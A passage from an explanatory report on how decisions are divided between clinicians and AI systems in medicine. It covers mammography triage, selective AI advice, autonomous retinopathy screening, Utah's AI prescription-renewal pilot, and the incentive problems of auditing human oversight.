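In MASAI, too, radiologists made every final decision. At least one radiologist read each scan, while the AI controlled how much human attention a woman received. This arrangement satisfies most of the reasons for human control, since patients still have a radiologist who can answer for the reading and radiologists keep their authority. The trial can't show whether the radiologists' final say improved on AI alone, because no group had its scans read only by AI.

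*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review, includes a simulation in which the AI cleared every scan that scored below a threshold, set so that about half of all scans would be cleared. In another study it covers, women whose scans the AI rated in the riskiest 1% were recalled unless a radiologist saw an obvious false alarm. The radiologist could still override the AI under this rule, but needed a stronger reason to do so.

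A threshold that works in one place may not work in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI cut reading time by 32% and raised cancer detection by 17.7%. But when the researchers ran the system at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, they had to reset its threshold because the new scans differed from the old ones. A hospital that let an AI clear scans by itself would need to keep checking for changes like this.

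#### Who should take the difficult cases?

Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, propose that AI work by itself on simple, low-risk tasks, while people lead on complex, high-risk ones and use the AI as a critic. Putting people in charge where mistakes would do the most harm fits most people's sense of responsibility. But it could lead to more harmful mistakes if the AI is also much better at the high-risk tasks, where accuracy matters more.

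Uncertain cases can also go to AI. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* tested several arrangements, including one in which the AI made the final decision in those cases. All of the arrangements with AI improved on unaided radiologists. This fits the car-loan experiment, in which underwriters did worst on complex applications. A hospital should therefore measure whether radiologists or AI do better on each kind of case before dividing cases between them.

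If the AI decides some cases alone, the hospital or the manufacturer would be responsible for scans that no radiologist saw. Many patients would object, judging by the Irish breast clinic survey. Radiologists would lose authority over routine scans but keep the cases that need them most, and some radiologists might welcome that.

### An AI that withholds advice

An AI can also be set to give no recommendation when its confidence is low, leaving the professional to decide unaided. Most professions can accept this change more easily because the professional keeps the final say in every case.

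Withholding an AI's uncertain predictions could improve accuracy. In Agarwal's experiment, radiologists became less accurate when they saw such predictions. But withholding them helps only if the person does better without them. If an AI is right in 70% of its uncertain cases and an unaided doctor is right in 60% of them, withholding the predictions may discard useful information.

Withholding advice on some decisions may also affect how people respond when the AI does give it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which people made a series of personal finance decisions. Some received AI advice every time, while others received it only some of the time, from an AI they knew was selective. The researchers chose the rounds without advice at random and kept the quality of the advice the same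 in both groups, so any difference came from how people reacted to a selective adviser.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the AI was selective, while those who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less. The first group seem to have found it tiring to keep comparing the AI's judgment with their own. When they received advice every time, they accepted less of it as the experiment went on, and rounds without advice reduced this decline. There was also some evidence that selective advice made their decisions more accurate, but the researchers treat that result as exploratory.

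Wolczynski and colleagues call the confident participants experts, but they were not credentialed professionals, and people can feel knowledgeable about money without being so. The experiment also did not test whether an AI can recognise when to withhold advice. All the advice was appropriate, so accepting more of it could only help. If an AI is sometimes wrong, greater acceptance might also increase automation bias.

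The idea is still worth testing on professionals. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which two of three departments stopped using AI results because they were too demanding to evaluate. Those departments might have kept using a selective AI. It would not change accountability or professional standing, and doctors would have to think for themselves about at least some patients.

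### AI that decides alone

The best-established medical AI that works alone screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first system allowed to screen for it without a clinician interpreting the images. An employee at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

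In the trial that supported the authorisation, the system detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and cleared about 91% of those without it. The AI's result is final mainly when it is negative, because a specialist can correct a false alarm, but a missed case may go unnoticed until the next test.

A somewhat less accurate eye examination can find more disease if far more people have it. The AI test misses about one in eight affected patients, but many people with diabetes are never examined. In a 2024 trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues with 164 young people, everyone offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist.

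The company behind IDx-DR accepted liability for the system's errors, which removes one of the main reasons for a doctor to insist on deciding. Accepting liability was practical because the system does one narrow task with a known error rate, so the company could estimate the cost. Primary care doctors also lose little professional standing by letting the system decide, because most would have referred the patient to a specialist instead of examining the retina themselves.

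#### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI made by Doctronic handles prescription renewal requests. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says the trial covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. The AI checks the patient's identity and prescription, collects medical information and either recommends a renewal or refers the request to a doctor. It can't issue new prescriptions, change treatment plans or renew controlled drugs.

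Doctronic's trial of AI prescription renewals in Utah has three phases. In the first, a doctor must authorise every renewal. The company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and random samples in the third. The trial was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so the AI was not yet deciding alone.

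In the first five months, the AI recommended renewing 72 of every 100 requests and referred the other 28. The reviewing doctors agreed with about 66 of the renewals and asked for more information about the other six. A second doctor reviewed those six and accepted all but about two. The doctors agreed with about 19 of the 28 referrals and thought the rest were too cautious.

These numbers probably overstate the AI's performance. A second doctor reviewed the requests that the first had doubts about, but apparently not those the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each request from information that the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might not have known about it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers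 whether the AI should be required to have access to the patient's health record, which might supply some of the information it misses. The state has also begun an independent review.

Utah's own early assessment, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents in about the first three months, but also no strong evidence of benefits yet. In the first phase, doctors are there to stop bad prescription renewals, so its results can't establish that later phases will be safe. If 3% of renewals were inappropriate, checking 10% of 1,000 renewals would cover only about three of the 30 bad ones.

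Responsibility is only partly settled. Doctronic's malpractice insurance covers the AI, according to Medical Economics (2026), so an injured patient may be able to get compensation. But according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, the state has agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company if the company keeps to its contract. The state also cannot revoke the AI's licence for careless renewals, as it could a doctor's, because the AI does not have one.

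Doctors' organisations have objected. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial, arguing that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused because a doctor was reviewing every renewal, which won't be the case in the later phases. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) also urged the board to preserve physician oversight. These objections partly defend doctors' authority, but they also raise a real concern for individual patients, since a renewal may be the only occasion when a doctor notices that someone needs a different drug.

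Utah is expanding the experiment anyway. By October 2026, its trials involved four companies: Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). That month, the state authorised an AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, but doctors must still review every case (WBAP, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal programme (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

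### Keeping the human decision and auditing overrides

An organisation that wants professionals to keep the final say can still check how well they use it. It could record every override, have specialists review a sample without knowing which answer came from the AI, and calculate *q* separately for alarms that professionals raised and those they dismissed. It should also review some cases where the professional and the AI agreed, to find errors that both made.

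A hospital would need to review about 80 of one radiologist's dismissals to estimate her *q* to within about 10 percentage points when it is near 70%. Few radiologists dismiss that many lung-clot flags in several years, so a hospital would usually learn more from an audit about a department or a type of scan than about an individual.

Northwell's expert review measured overrides in a similar way, but it examined old scans and didn't test whether an audit improves later decisions. An audit could also discourage good overrides, and requiring professionals to document them might do the same.

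#### Why careful checking gets more expensive

Auditing overrides also does little to motivate people to look for errors. Gérard Cachon and Hamsa Bastani of the Wharton School argue that motivating them becomes harder as AI improves. When errors are rare, careful checking almost never changes the result, so an employer has to offer more to make it worthwhile. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls this the human-AI contracting paradox.

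Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer $2 worth of effort and catches 80% of the AI's errors. Her employer pays her a bonus for each correct final answer. If the AI is wrong with probability *p*, checking raises her chance of earning the bonus by 0.8*p*, so she will check only if

bonus > $2 / (0.8*p*)

| How often the AI is wrong | Bonus needed for each correct answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | $25 |
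| 1% | $250 |
| 0.1% | $2,500 |

The employer would have to pay this bonus in nearly every case, because the answer is nearly always right whether or not the professional checks it. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that, under their assumptions, no payment based only on the accuracy of the final answers can avoid this problem. A more complicated bonus may grow more slowly but still grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer.

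The proposed solution is to plant errors, as airport security does, and pay a bonus for catching them. If 5% of cases contain a planted error, any bonus above $50 is enough to make the same reviewer check carefully. She will catch about four planted errors in every 100 cases, so the bonuses cost her employer about $2 per case, however accurate the AI is. The planted errors have to look like real ones, or she could learn to recognize them and check the other cases less carefully.

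In the model, reviewers care only about money and effort. Doctors also care about their patients and fear lawsuits, so many would check carefully without a bonus. But if an AI is wrong once in 1,000 scans, a radiologist who catches 80% of its errors will find one error in every 1,250 scans she checks. Even a conscientious radiologist might decide that she could help patients more by doing something else.

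Cachon therefore thinks the more useful skill is knowing which tasks the AI handles reliably. Staying alert is easier when errors fall mostly in a recognisable group of cases, such as patients with a rare condition. An AI that is excellent at most scans and predictably poor at a few may be safer to supervise than one that is slightly more accurate overall but fails unpredictably.

Auditing professionals' overrides of the AI leaves them in charge and able to respond to the individual patient, so it preserves most of what they value about the final say. It improves accuracy only if the organisation acts on the results. For example, if an audit showed that radiologists were usually wrong to dismiss the AI's flags on one type of scan, the hospital could require a second radiologist to agree before anyone dismissed such a flag.
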